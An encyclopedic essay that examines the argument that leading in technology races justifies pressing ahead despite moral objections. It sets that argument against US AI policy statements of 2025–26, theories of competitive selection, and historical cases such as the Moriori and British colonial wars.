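# The argument that winning technology races justifies advancing despite moral objections

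## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

People who make the dominance argument claim that societies that lead in breakthrough technologies come to dominate others, and that a society should therefore press ahead with such technologies even when other people object on moral grounds. Politicians and strategists have applied versions of it to warships, factories and the atomic bomb. In the 2020s, people usually apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), and usually when discussing the rivalry between the United States and China.

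A technology race is a contest in which each party speeds up development of a technology because it fears another will have it first. In an arms race, each side develops or builds up weapons in response to the other. Either can grow out of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

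Superintelligence, in technical writing, means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Senator Bernie Sanders, cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, adds that such a system could operate beyond human control. President Donald Trump wants the word to replace "artificial intelligence". *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House* (De La Garza, 2026) reported a post of 8 October 2026 in which he called anyone who kept using the old term "THE ENEMY". An American official who says "Super Intelligence" after that date may simply mean AI.

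### The argument in five steps

Its proponents seldom set the argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs:

1. Societies compete with one another for security, wealth and influence.
2. Those that lead in breakthrough technologies come to dominate those that do not.
3. A society that holds back on moral grounds falls behind, and so loses the power to act on its morals.
4. Its rivals will not hold back.
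5. It should therefore advance, whatever others object.

Step 3 gives the argument most of its persuasive force because it appeals to the objector's own values. It tells her that if she refuses to build the technology, the people who do build it will decide what happens to everything she cares about. Without this step, the proponent would only be setting power against conscience, and a person with firm moral convictions could dismiss the argument. Writers on social evolution, including Andrew Schmookler and Allan Dafoe, have proposed reasons why competition might put societies that show restraint at a disadvantage. The step tacitly assumes that a society loses power in general by abstaining from a single technology, and that a society that sets its scruples aside in order to win will still have them afterwards.

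Step 2 is vague because "lead" can mean inventing a technology first, fielding it first, using it most widely or selling it to the most countries. "Dominate" can mean anything from conquest to writing the technical standards that others follow. A proponent can support the step with evidence about one pair of meanings and then draw a conclusion about another.

Step 4 also has two readings. Rivals might proceed whatever we do, so our restraint would gain us nothing. Or they might proceed only because they expect us to, so our own haste helps drive them and an agreement could stop both sides. Much of the disagreement over AI policy in 2026 is about which reading is true of China.

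The first four steps describe how the world works, and the fifth is about what to do. Something has to connect them. The usual connection is a weighing of harms, which a short inequality makes plain. Let *d* be the amount by which advancing lowers the chance that a rival comes to dominate. Let *L* be the harm of that domination, and *C* the cost of advancing, in which we count accidents along with whatever is wrong with the technology itself. The argument then recommends advancing when

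*d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that advancing cuts the chance of domination from 30 per cent to 20. Then *d* is 0.1, and the argument succeeds only if the costs of advancing come to less than a tenth of the harm of being dominated. Steps 2, 3 and 4 all bear on *d*. If technological leads fade quickly, *d* is small. If rivals would have stopped when we stopped, *d* is small again, and a security dilemma shrinks it further, since each burst of speed on our side produces one on theirs. None of the five steps bears on how bad the rival's rule would be. A proponent has to bring that in separately, and nearly always does, by way of a comparison between his own side's values and the other's. (Some moral philosophers would refuse to enter a wrong in *C* at all, as though it were a price one could pay.)

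### Prediction, prudence and justification

People who use the slogan that leaders win may mean any of three things. They may be predicting that the societies that lead will prevail. They may be advising their own society to lead for that reason. Or they may be claiming that winning justifies what the winner did, and so answers the moral objection.

A country can accept the prediction that the leader in AI will dominate and still reject the advice to race. A small country might instead ally itself with the likely winner or work for a treaty. In September 2017, when Russia was not the leader in AI, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in it would become the ruler of the world. His much-quoted remark is on its face a prediction, and listeners drew their own conclusions about what to do.

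There is a wider gap between advising a side to win and claiming that victory would prove it right. The advice can be sound even for someone whose cause is bad, while the justification would apply to whichever side won. A quick way to tell which claim a speaker is making is to ask whether they would accept a rival's victory as proof that the rival deserved it. Hardly any American official or executive who talks about winning the AI race would. They think their side should try to win, and they add that its values deserve to prevail. Some accelerationist manifestos, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, come closer to claiming that victory justifies the winner.

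### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In the statement that follows, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprinted the plan's introduction with comments in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The introduction states almost all of step 2: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The same sentence on the government's *AI Action Plan* website has "security" in place of "military".

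The drafters then write that the United States and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race." The sentence includes nothing about what the earlier victory achieved. The space race is an odd precedent for a claim about dominance, because the Soviet Union remained a military rival for another two decades after American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

To lead, according to the plan, the United States must have the most powerful AI systems. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, also emphasizes uses of the technology as the source of growth, and getting other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. These aims can conflict. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, sees a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worry about their dependence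 on American cloud providers.

The drafters explicitly make a claim about values. They say winning will bring a golden age of human flourishing. They want AI that protects free speech and leading open models "founded on American values". They also tell the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. These points all concern *L* in the inequality. On this view, it matters who leads because of what the leader would do with the lead.

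The drafters do not treat every objection as an obstacle. They complain of "red tape" and "onerous regulation", but they also call for monitoring of unforeseen risks from AI, and the summary lists investment in biosecurity and research on interpretability and control (ways of seeing inside AI systems and keeping them in check). The announcement is similarly mixed. In it, the White House (2025) quoted both Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who called winning the race "non-negotiable", and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, who wanted to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". Business leaders mostly emphasised speed. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), for example, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the "mission to win the AI race" and the removal of roadblocks. The argument is prudential but includes a moral case,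 which could in principle count against a particular use of AI.

### "Speed wins": the Department of War

Six months later, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made a harder version of the argument. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", which is the most direct official statement of the trade-off at the centre of the dominance argument.

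In the notation above, Hegseth asserts that *d* × *L* exceeds the part of *C* that comes from AI systems not doing what their operators intend. He gives no estimate of either quantity in the unclassified text, and he tells his officials to accept the conclusion. The orders that follow all favor faster deployment. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, which becomes a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Officials must report deployment speed and cycle times each month for seven flagship projects, one of which covers AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth orders no comparable measure of how often the systems depart from their operators' aims. He says questions of risk should be approached "as if we were at war".

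The argument also faces a practical difficulty. A system that does not reliably pursue its operator's aims may not add to its operator's power, so poor alignment reduces *d* as well as increasing *C*. CNAS (2026) took roughly this line. It called the strategy's urgency appropriate, given China's own work on military AI, but argued that even with a matching tolerance for risk, alignment would only become more important.

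The trade-off has since spread within the department. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a later strategy for running AI models aboard warships and with Marine Corps expeditionary units, including where an enemy has jammed communications. Its drafters also treat delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Under Secretary Emil Michael summarized the doctrine as "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

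The closest official counterpart to Step 5, the instruction to advance regardless of others' objections, is the Department of War's passage on "Responsible AI". In its heading, Hegseth promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He orders the department to use models free of any supplier's usage policy that might limit lawful military applications, and to put standard "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. These orders keep the law as a limit but exclude suppliers' moral objections to lawful uses.

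The department has meanwhile been in court with one such supplier, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. After the two disagreed over limits on military use, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The panel was split, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to deny the request, arguing that the case raises no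 legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The case matters for the dominance argument because the objector is one of the firms whose work the American lead depends on. In most statements of the argument, the "others" with moral qualms are foreigners, activists or some future historian. A government that overrides such a firm may win its compliance but lose the cooperation needed to stay ahead.

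### Karp and Zamiska

The fullest corporate statement of the argument comes from two executives at Palantir, which sells data and AI software to defence and intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp, its chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, argue that only a union of the state and the software industry will keep the United States and its allies "as dominant in this century as they were in the last". They recall that Silicon Valley once produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles, and that government money paid for early work on computing and AI, before the industry turned to photo-sharing apps and online advertising. They want the industry to work with the state again, and to people uneasy about blending business with national purpose they reply that "purity comes at a cost".

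*The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir's 2026 summary of the book in 22 points, is blunter. Karp and Zamiska write that somebody will build AI weapons, so the question is who will build them and for what purpose. They say that "our adversaries will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about the merits of military technology. "They will proceed." This is the unconditional reading of step 4, and the summary offers no evidence for it. Their version of step 3 is that free societies need "something more than moral appeal" to prevail, namely hard power, which software will supply in this century.

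Unlike the Department of War, Karp and Zamiska present all this as a moral duty. They argue that engineers owe a debt to the country that made their industry possible, and so are obliged to help defend it. They think the West deserves defending because the protection of individual rights against the state took its modern shape there, and they say no country has done more than the United States to advance progressive values. They leave room for dissent about whether to fight abroad, but write that a society can continue that argument while it builds better rifles or software for the marines it has already sent. This separates the ethics of making a weapon from the ethics of using it, and offers little answer to an engineer who objects to making one. Robbins raises a similar complaint in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, arguing that the book's seven-page chapter on engineers who "did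 not sign up to develop weapons" is too short for questions of necessary violence and just war.

In places the two men come close to the justification. They write that the public will forgive a ruling class its decadence only if it delivers growth and security, and they sort cultures into those that have produced "wonders" and those that have proved "middling, and worse". Both remarks treat performance as a measure of worth, but the two men stop short of saying that victory makes the victor right. The rest of the book also counts against that reading, since they would plainly not concede that an authoritarian state had earned its position by building better software.

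### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Trump gave the shortest version of the argument, in response to a moral objection from inside the industry. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for slower development of AI so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. The next day the news agency AP reported, in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, that Trump had told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to MeriTalk, he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on 14 September and called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, wrote that this was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against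 calls for safety regulation.

Taken literally, the slogan is a prediction, and it has almost no content until someone specifies what winning AI means. Trump used it as a prudential reason not to slow down. He also presented *C* as small. He dismissed the gravest warnings, suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, and told reporters that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", though he allowed that some regulation might be necessary. In AP's report, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, weighed the risks and the race more evenly. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", and he wanted the United States to keep its edge over China, because losing it would threaten national security.

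Altman had rejected the inference itself when he backed Amodei that weekend. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in a post quoted in AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), and he asked the government for help with international coordination. He runs one of the companies in the race and stands to gain if it continues, so his remark is harder to dismiss as an outsider's objection, though a company near the front also has something to gain from a slower race. His request makes sense only if China's conduct depends partly on America's. Sanders made the same assumption when he called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a pause. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had earlier called efforts to slow AI an "impossible endeavor", according to MeriTalk.

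## Why might competition between societies favour powerful technology?

Hegseth and Karp assume that a society which holds back will lose ground to one that does not. Andrew Bard Schmookler, an American writer who did not want anyone to race, proposed a reason why that might be so. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) asked why civilisation has served human needs so badly if people freely chose it. He answered that competition between societies spreads whatever makes them powerful, whether or not anyone would choose it, and he called this the selection for power. Schmookler dates the idea to 1970, and he published it while the United States and the Soviet Union were still adding to their nuclear arsenals.

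### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler asks the reader to imagine several neighbouring tribes that can live in peace as long as all of them want it. If one tribe wants to expand, it may destroy a neighbour and settle the empty land, or conquer another and reorganise it to serve the conqueror. A third tribe may flee to a remote, poorer place, leaving its territory to the aggressor. A fourth may defend itself, but to do that it has to match the weapons or organisation that made the aggressor strong.

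When an expanding society threatens a peaceful one, there are four possible outcomes: destruction, absorption and transformation, withdrawal, and imitation. The ways of power spread in all four. Destruction removes the peaceful way of life along with the people who lived it, and absorption replaces it. Withdrawal only delays this until the expanding society learns to reach the mountains or the jungle too. Imitation saves the tribe but makes it more like its enemy. In Schmookler's words, "no one is free to choose peace", because any single society can force all the others to seek power.

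He illustrates the outcomes with examples from recorded history. When Melos resisted Athens, the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children, and sent five hundred colonists to live there. Absorption could be harsh, as when the Assyrians pulled down temples and deported whole peoples, or milder, as under the Romans, who mostly left local customs alone once their rule was secure. Japan, his example of imitation, saw the European powers divide up much of Asia and industrialised to avoid being next.

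Competition can select among societies only if they are in contact, no authority stands above them, and they differ enough from one another. Schmookler thinks farming created these conditions. Hunter-gatherer bands could grow only as large as wild food allowed, and they could not differ very much. Farming societies could keep growing until they ran into each other, and they could organise themselves in many more ways. From then on, societies met the two requirements of Darwin's theory, a variety of forms and a consistent criterion for selecting among them.

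In Schmookler's theory, competition between societies favours competitive power, and technology is only part of that power. He expects ironworkers to prevail over people who have only copper, but he also expects societies with strong leadership and coherent organisation to prevail over looser ones. Ideology and a people's psychology matter too. A state could therefore lead in technology and still lose, which makes it hard to infer directly from his theory the second step of the dominance argument, that leaders in breakthrough technologies come to dominate.

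He allows that weak societies can survive beside strong ones for centuries, and that some things, such as antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty, spread because people want them. He also doesn't think anyone has to be obsessed with power for selection to favour it. When coal dust blackened Britain, birds ate the pale moths and the species darkened over generations, but being dark did not become the purpose of a moth's life. He claims only that selection for power has been an extremely important force among several.

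### The Chatham Islands, 1835

The Moriori, the Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, are as hard a case as any for defenders of restraint. According to Moriori tradition, a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing, probably in the sixteenth century. Men who quarrelled fought with staffs under set rules and stopped at first blood. The law suited a small population on remote islands, where a few feuds might have ruined everyone, and the Moriori kept it for many generations.

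In November and December 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship. They had guns and began to walk the land and claim it. The Moriori, roughly 1,700 people, met in council. The historian Michael King's *Moriori* (1989) recounts that younger men wanted to fight because the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers, but elders answered that Nunuku's law was binding even when inconvenient. The elders prevailed, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources.

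The invaders attacked before they had received the offer. They killed around 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest, and disease, overwork and despair killed many more. By 1862 only 101 remained. In 1870 a New Zealand court awarded the invaders and their kin more than 97 per cent of the land. (The Moriori did not die out, as New Zealand schoolbooks long taught. Their descendants signed a settlement with the Crown in 2020.)

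This story includes destruction, absorption and withdrawal, three of Schmookler's four outcomes. The two tribes that destroyed and absorbed the Moriori had themselves withdrawn from their home district of Taranaki. Rivals with more muskets had driven them out in the wars that followed the arrival of firearms in New Zealand.

The Moriori case supports much of the dominance argument. The Moriori sincerely held to their moral rule and suffered greatly for it, but it did not protect them from people who did not share it, and they had no higher authority within reach to help them. They also lost nearly all their power to live by that rule in future, as step 3 of the argument predicts.

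The example gives weaker support for leading in technology. The invaders got their guns by trade and coerced a European crew into carrying them, so their advantage lay in access to other people's inventions. The Moriori had also given up killing altogether, which left them much more exposed than a society that forgoes one dangerous technology but keeps its other means of defence. It is also uncertain whether fighting would have saved them, since they had the numbers but not the guns.

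### Imitation, and competition without conquest

Most states under threat escape the fate of the Moriori by copying their rivals. Imitation is near the centre of Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, which explains how states behave by the absence of any government above them. Waltz argued that states copy the methods of more successful ones, above all their weapons, because falling behind exposes them to harm. As a result, competitors grow alike. This is a kind of selection, but it acts on practices rather than states, and it can run its course in a decade without any state disappearing.

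Allan Dafoe extended the idea to technology in general in 2015. He was then an academic political scientist and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the AI race. His thesis, military-economic adaptationism, is that military and economic competition keeps societies on certain technological paths. Historians who denied that technology drives history often replied that it merely opens a door. Dafoe accepts that image, but in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025), a podcast interview, he added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

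When a new technology appears, many groups can at first ignore it or use it however they please. Then one group finds a use that gives it an advantage, and the others eventually have to adopt the technology or lose resources to those who have. Dafoe includes economic competition, so this pressure can arise without invasion, as when a country's industries lose their markets. The mechanism requires that the technology confer an advantage over others and that the groups be competing. If either condition fails, people remain free to decline the technology.

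Dafoe was arguing with scholars known as social constructivists, who explain a technology by the interests and quarrels of the people who shaped it and the designs they tried and abandoned. Studied that closely, even the bicycle might have turned out differently. Dafoe thinks both camps can be right, but at different scales. People's choices are visible in a single laboratory or cabinet room over a few years, while patterns that no one planned appear across many societies over thousands of years. Archaeologists generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig, and farming spread even though, as he told 80,000 Hours, the health and welfare of the median person probably declined for a long time afterwards.

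This scope condition matters to the dominance argument because its proponents take a large-scale pattern, in which technology-seeking societies seem always to win in the end, and apply it to small-scale decisions, such as whether one government should waive its safety reviews this year. Military-economic adaptationism does not settle that kind of question. Dafoe himself thinks individuals matter enormously at pivotal moments, and gave that as one of his reasons for moving to DeepMind, where he could advise decision-makers.

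Dafoe does not use the thesis to excuse anyone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that constructivists were tired of hearing people defend harmful technologies by saying that competition left them no choice. Dafoe answered that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of where structural forces will resist change, so that they can work on changes that will last. He also described other reasons why a technology can be hard to dislodge. American cities, for instance, spread out around the car, and sunk costs now keep them that way. A technology's persistence is therefore poor evidence that competition selected it.

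### A worked example

A small calculation shows both the strength of selection and its blind spot. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that technology-seeking societies begin as 1 per cent of all societies, and that competition raises their odds (their number divided by the number of the others) by 10 per cent each generation. The odds start at 1 to 99. After *n* generations they are

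1.1ⁿ ÷ 99,

which reaches 1, an even split, when *n* is about 48. With 25 years to a generation that is 1,200 years. A slight advantage has turned a tiny minority into half the world, and after another 48 generations they would make up 99 per cent of it.

Suppose the contest also carries a 1 per cent chance in each generation of ruining seekers and abstainers alike. The chance of surviving 48 generations is then 0.99 to the power of 48, or about 62 per cent. The chance of surviving until the 99 per cent mark is about 38 per cent.

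The added danger does nothing to slow the seekers' rise in the histories that continue. If *r* is the risk that all share, the expected growth of both groups falls by the same factor, 1 − *r*, and the seekers' relative advantage is

1.1 × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*) = 1.1,

just as before. The risk cancels out. A loss that falls on the seekers alone would not cancel. If accidents with their own technology cost them 5 per cent of their number each generation, their advantage would shrink to 1.045 and they would need about 104 generations to reach half. At 10 per cent they would decline. Selection can weed out a technology that harms only its users. It acts on relative advantage, so it has no such effect on a technology that endangers everybody.

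In the notation of the dominance argument, the part of *C* that all societies share plays no role in determining who prevails, though it may be the largest part of what anyone ought to care about. People who live at the halfway mark will also find it hard to judge. They can look back on 48 generations in which technology-seekers gained and catastrophe never came, and may conclude that the worriers were wrong. That would be survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted long enough to be observed, since the other 38 per cent of histories have no one in them to write it down. (Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has applied selection reasoning to AI systems that compete with one another.)

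### Testing the mechanism

A theory like this is hard to test, although examples are easy to find. The main problem, as Schmookler saw, is that the great trends in history have made societies more powerful, but this does not prove that competition for power caused them. Most of the same changes also help people get other things they want. Railways, for example, carry both troops and grain, so free choice explains their spread about as well as compulsion does.

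In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and colleagues simulated the rise of large states in Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. They divided the land into a grid of small communities that fought one another, and winners could impose their culture on losers. Military technologies, chiefly those based on the horse, spread outward from the steppe and made warfare more intense, while rugged terrain protected defenders. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in the historical data on where large states arose, but only 16 per cent when the researchers removed the effect of the spreading military technologies.

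That is good evidence that military competition affected where large states formed, although another process that also spread from the steppe might produce a similar map. The result fits the dominance argument less well than it first appears to, because war in this model selected for the burdensome institutions that hold large groups of strangers together, not for superior weaponry. The weapons spread across frontiers and gave every society more to lose.

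In *Rise of the War Machines*, Turchin, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used Seshat, a databank of coded historical evidence, to test what predicted change in the main military technologies of pre-industrial societies worldwide over almost 10,000 years. The strongest predictors were world population, connections between regions, and a few enabling advances such as iron metallurgy and horse riding. The population, territory and administrative sophistication of individual states made little difference. So military technology advanced mostly through the whole network of societies in contact, and large or well-governed states had no special control over it. This supports the claim that societies face pressure to keep up with one another, but weakens the claim that one society can keep a lead to itself.

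In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad test whether competition between states favours technology, using direct measures of technology from the industrial period. They try to explain why adoption comes in waves, with many technologies spreading quickly through many countries at once. They argue that a new technology hurts people whose money or skills are tied to the old one, and these people lobby their government to block it. A government that fears other states has a reason to overrule them.

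One formal model represents the pressure on governments as a ratio, τ = *p*/γ, where *p* is the chance of a disagreement with another state and γ measures how widely states differ in capabilities. When the differences are large, the weaker side usually backs down, and a little extra technology changes nothing. When states are closely matched, more disagreements become contests, and a modest improvement may decide one. Support for new technology therefore rises with τ, and even firms that dislike the technology resist it less, because they too would suffer if their country lost.

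To test this, Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies, from railways and telephones to tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset, and their main regression uses more than 82,000. They measured how concentrated power was each year using every state's share of six resources: total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. The index runs from 0, where all states are equal, to 1, where one state has everything.

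Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in the index of concentration went with a rise of nearly a third in the average growth of technology use, from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. The effect was larger than those of civil war, interstate war or a change in political regime. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, made the relationship about 20 per cent stronger. If people simply adopted whatever improved their lives, there would be no reason to expect this difference, though two technologies are limited evidence.

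Milner and Solstad also checked the order of events. Past changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict later concentration. They acknowledge that the test shows sequence, not cause, and that a state's capabilities are hard to separate from its technology, because the capabilities index includes steel and energy. The result held when they removed those two. Their variables together explain only about 9 per cent of the variation in individual countries' adoption of individual technologies.

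Sweden's first railways show how this pressure works. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than twenty-five years. Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen had tried twice in the 1840s to raise private money and failed. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. Then, in October 1853, the Crimean War broke out more than a thousand miles away. Nobody in Stockholm expected an immediate attack, but Europe had become less safe, and parliament soon approved the money. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Members had known for years that trains could move troops, but the war made the need urgent. By the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

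Sweden's experience gives some support to the dominance argument. A government under pressure overrode objectors, and its people got cheaper freight and faster travel. But Sweden did not lead in railways or come to dominate any other country. Milner and Solstad studied the adoption of technology, not its invention, and did not examine whether the fastest adopters prevailed over the others. They also found more wars and armed disputes in periods when power was less concentrated, which were the same periods when technology spread faster. If one country achieved the unchallenged technological dominance the White House hopes for, power would become more concentrated and, on their evidence, the spread of new technology should slow.

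### From the mechanism to the advice

Natural selection works by death, but states seldom die. Waltz made this point himself when he compared them with firms, which often fail. States that are absorbed can also regain their independence. In 1984 Schmookler gave the Soviet absorption of Lithuania as an example of what eventually happens to the weak, but Lithuania declared its independence again six years later. Governments also need more than power against foreigners to survive. The Soviet Union had enormous military strength and no foreign army had defeated it, yet it broke up in 1991. Schmookler quotes the Shah of Iran, who said in 1978 that a third-class country "will be crushed" and drove his people to modernise accordingly. A revolution at home removed the Shah the next year.

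Because competition eliminates societies so rarely and so slowly, it spreads technology mostly through imitation, which erodes leads. Milner and Solstad cite estimates that most countries get around 90 per cent or more of their technology-based productivity growth from technology developed abroad. In Schmookler's parable, the aggressor loses its advantage once its neighbours learn its methods. This kind of competition explains well why it is dangerous for a society to fall far behind, but it gives much less reason to think that the leader will stay ahead or be able to dominate a society that arrives second.

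Competition does not consistently put moral societies at a disadvantage, either. Groups whose members trust one another, pay their taxes and make sacrifices for strangers tend to beat groups whose members do not, which is why Turchin and his colleagues put cooperative institutions at the centre of their model. Much of morality therefore makes a society stronger. Schmookler, however, thinks the struggle between societies may select against moral sensitivity, and points out that people often confine their moral rules to their own side. Both views can be true if competition favours societies whose members treat one another decently and outsiders ruthlessly.

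That possibility is a problem for step 3 of the dominance argument, that a society must win to keep the power to act on its values. In the parable, the tribe that successfully defends itself does so by becoming more like the one it feared. If a free society has to adopt its rival's habits of secrecy, surveillance or haste to win, it still suffers part of the harm it hoped to avoid, which is *L* in the inequality. How large a part depends on the technology and on what winning requires. Sweden, for example, gave up very little when it built railways.

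Schmookler offers his theory as the diagnosis of a problem, and it does not justify the strong in doing as they like. The process he describes operates regardless of human welfare, so success in it is not a sign of merit, as Social Darwinists have supposed it to be. He compares people who live comfortably in powerful societies to a dairy cow, which is well fed until it is worth more as meat. He wants to end the anarchy that drives the selection by creating institutions that use power to restrain power, though he admits that it is far from clear how to build them or what they should look like. On his account, a tribe with an aggressive neighbour cannot make itself safe by choosing peace on its own, but the tribes could become safe together if they managed to set up an authority over all of them.

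## When has a technological lead brought lasting dominance?

The best evidence for the dominance argument comes from the nineteenth century, when European states with steam engines and modern guns fought opponents who had neither.

### Gunboats and machine guns

In the First Opium War (1839–42), Britain attacked China after Chinese officials destroyed a huge stock of opium that British merchants had shipped from India. The first British expedition had about 4,000 soldiers, sixteen warships and four armed steamers, and reinforcements later brought the army to roughly 12,000. The emperor nominally had some 800,000 soldiers, but most were in garrisons scattered across the country, and many carried matchlock muskets or bows.

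Sailing warships could bombard a coast, but they struggled to go upriver against the current. The East India Company's *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer 184 feet long, drew only about six feet of water and could steam upriver. According to Saylor Academy's textbook account, *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies*, the British steamers quickly defeated the outdated Chinese junks. In the summer of 1842, steamers towed the sailing ships up the Yangtze, and the army took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal that carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government gave in within weeks. It ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports, accepted low tariffs and paid an indemnity. Common estimates put British deaths in battle below a hundred and Chinese killed and wounded at 18,000 to 20,000. Disease killed several times as many British as the fighting did.

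The technological gap was wider still at Omdurman, outside Khartoum. On 2 September 1898 General Herbert Kitchener, with about 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, faced about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had ruled Sudan since 1885. Kitchener had artillery, magazine rifles and 44 Maxim machine guns, more than half of them on gunboats in the Nile. Most of the Mahdists had spears and swords, and they charged across open ground. By midday about 10,000 of them were dead. Kitchener lost 48 men, 21 of them in a cavalry charge with lances, the only part of the battle in which British technology mattered little. Britain then controlled Sudan until 1956.

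Daniel Headrick, an American historian, asked in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) how Europeans had conquered so much so quickly. Two years earlier, he had argued in an article that the river steamboat let a fairly small force control large parts of China, according to the summary in *Imperialism and War Technology*. The book adds other tools, each of which removed a different obstacle. Quinine kept Europeans alive in malarial country. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns let a small column beat a large army. Submarine cables, railways and the Suez Canal let a government in London learn of a distant war and send troops to it. According to a 2017 review on the blog Restating the Obvious, Headrick placed information and organisation above the machines. Omdurman fits that reading, since Kitchener had spent most of 1897 building a railway across the Nubian Desert, and some of his gunboats travelled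 along it in pieces.

These two wars are good evidence for the second step of the dominance argument. The side with the better technology won with very few losses and dictated terms that lasted for generations. Chinese leaders still cite the Opium War as proof that a backward country gets beaten. That war also had moral objectors in Britain. William Gladstone told the House of Commons in April 1840 that he knew of no war more unjust in its origin, but the government survived the subsequent vote by a margin of nine. Britain went on to win the war, though hardly any historian now thinks Gladstone was wrong about the opium.

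### Where the same lead failed

Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can assume without argument that technology was the cause of victory. One way to avoid this is to look for battles that the better-equipped side lost, such as the Mahdists' defeat of an Egyptian army in November 1883. The army of about 8,000, under a British officer, William Hicks, had modern rifles, German field guns and several machine guns. But Hicks's men were thirsty, lost and badly led, and the Mahdists surrounded them and killed nearly all of them.

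Britain had a similar experience in 1842, the year of its triumph on the Yangtze. That January, about 4,500 soldiers of the British garrison in Kabul and some 12,000 camp followers began to retreat through the snowy mountain passes. Britain had no equivalent there of the steamers it could send up a Chinese river, and Afghans on the heights shot at the column with long-barrelled muskets that outranged the army's own. A week later a single European, an army surgeon, rode into the fort at Jalalabad.

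In *Power over Peoples*, Headrick traces Western conquest from the Portuguese voyages of the 1430s to the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and examines why the same equipment succeeded in one place and failed in another. Portuguese sailing ships dominated the Indian Ocean for a century but could not overcome Muslim galleys in the Red Sea, where reefs and unpredictable winds favoured vessels with oars. Spanish soldiers who had conquered Mexico and Peru failed in Chile with the same weapons and methods. The Mapuche there learned to ride, fought the Spanish cavalry with pikes, drove the settlers out of the south after 1598, and kept their independence until the 1880s.

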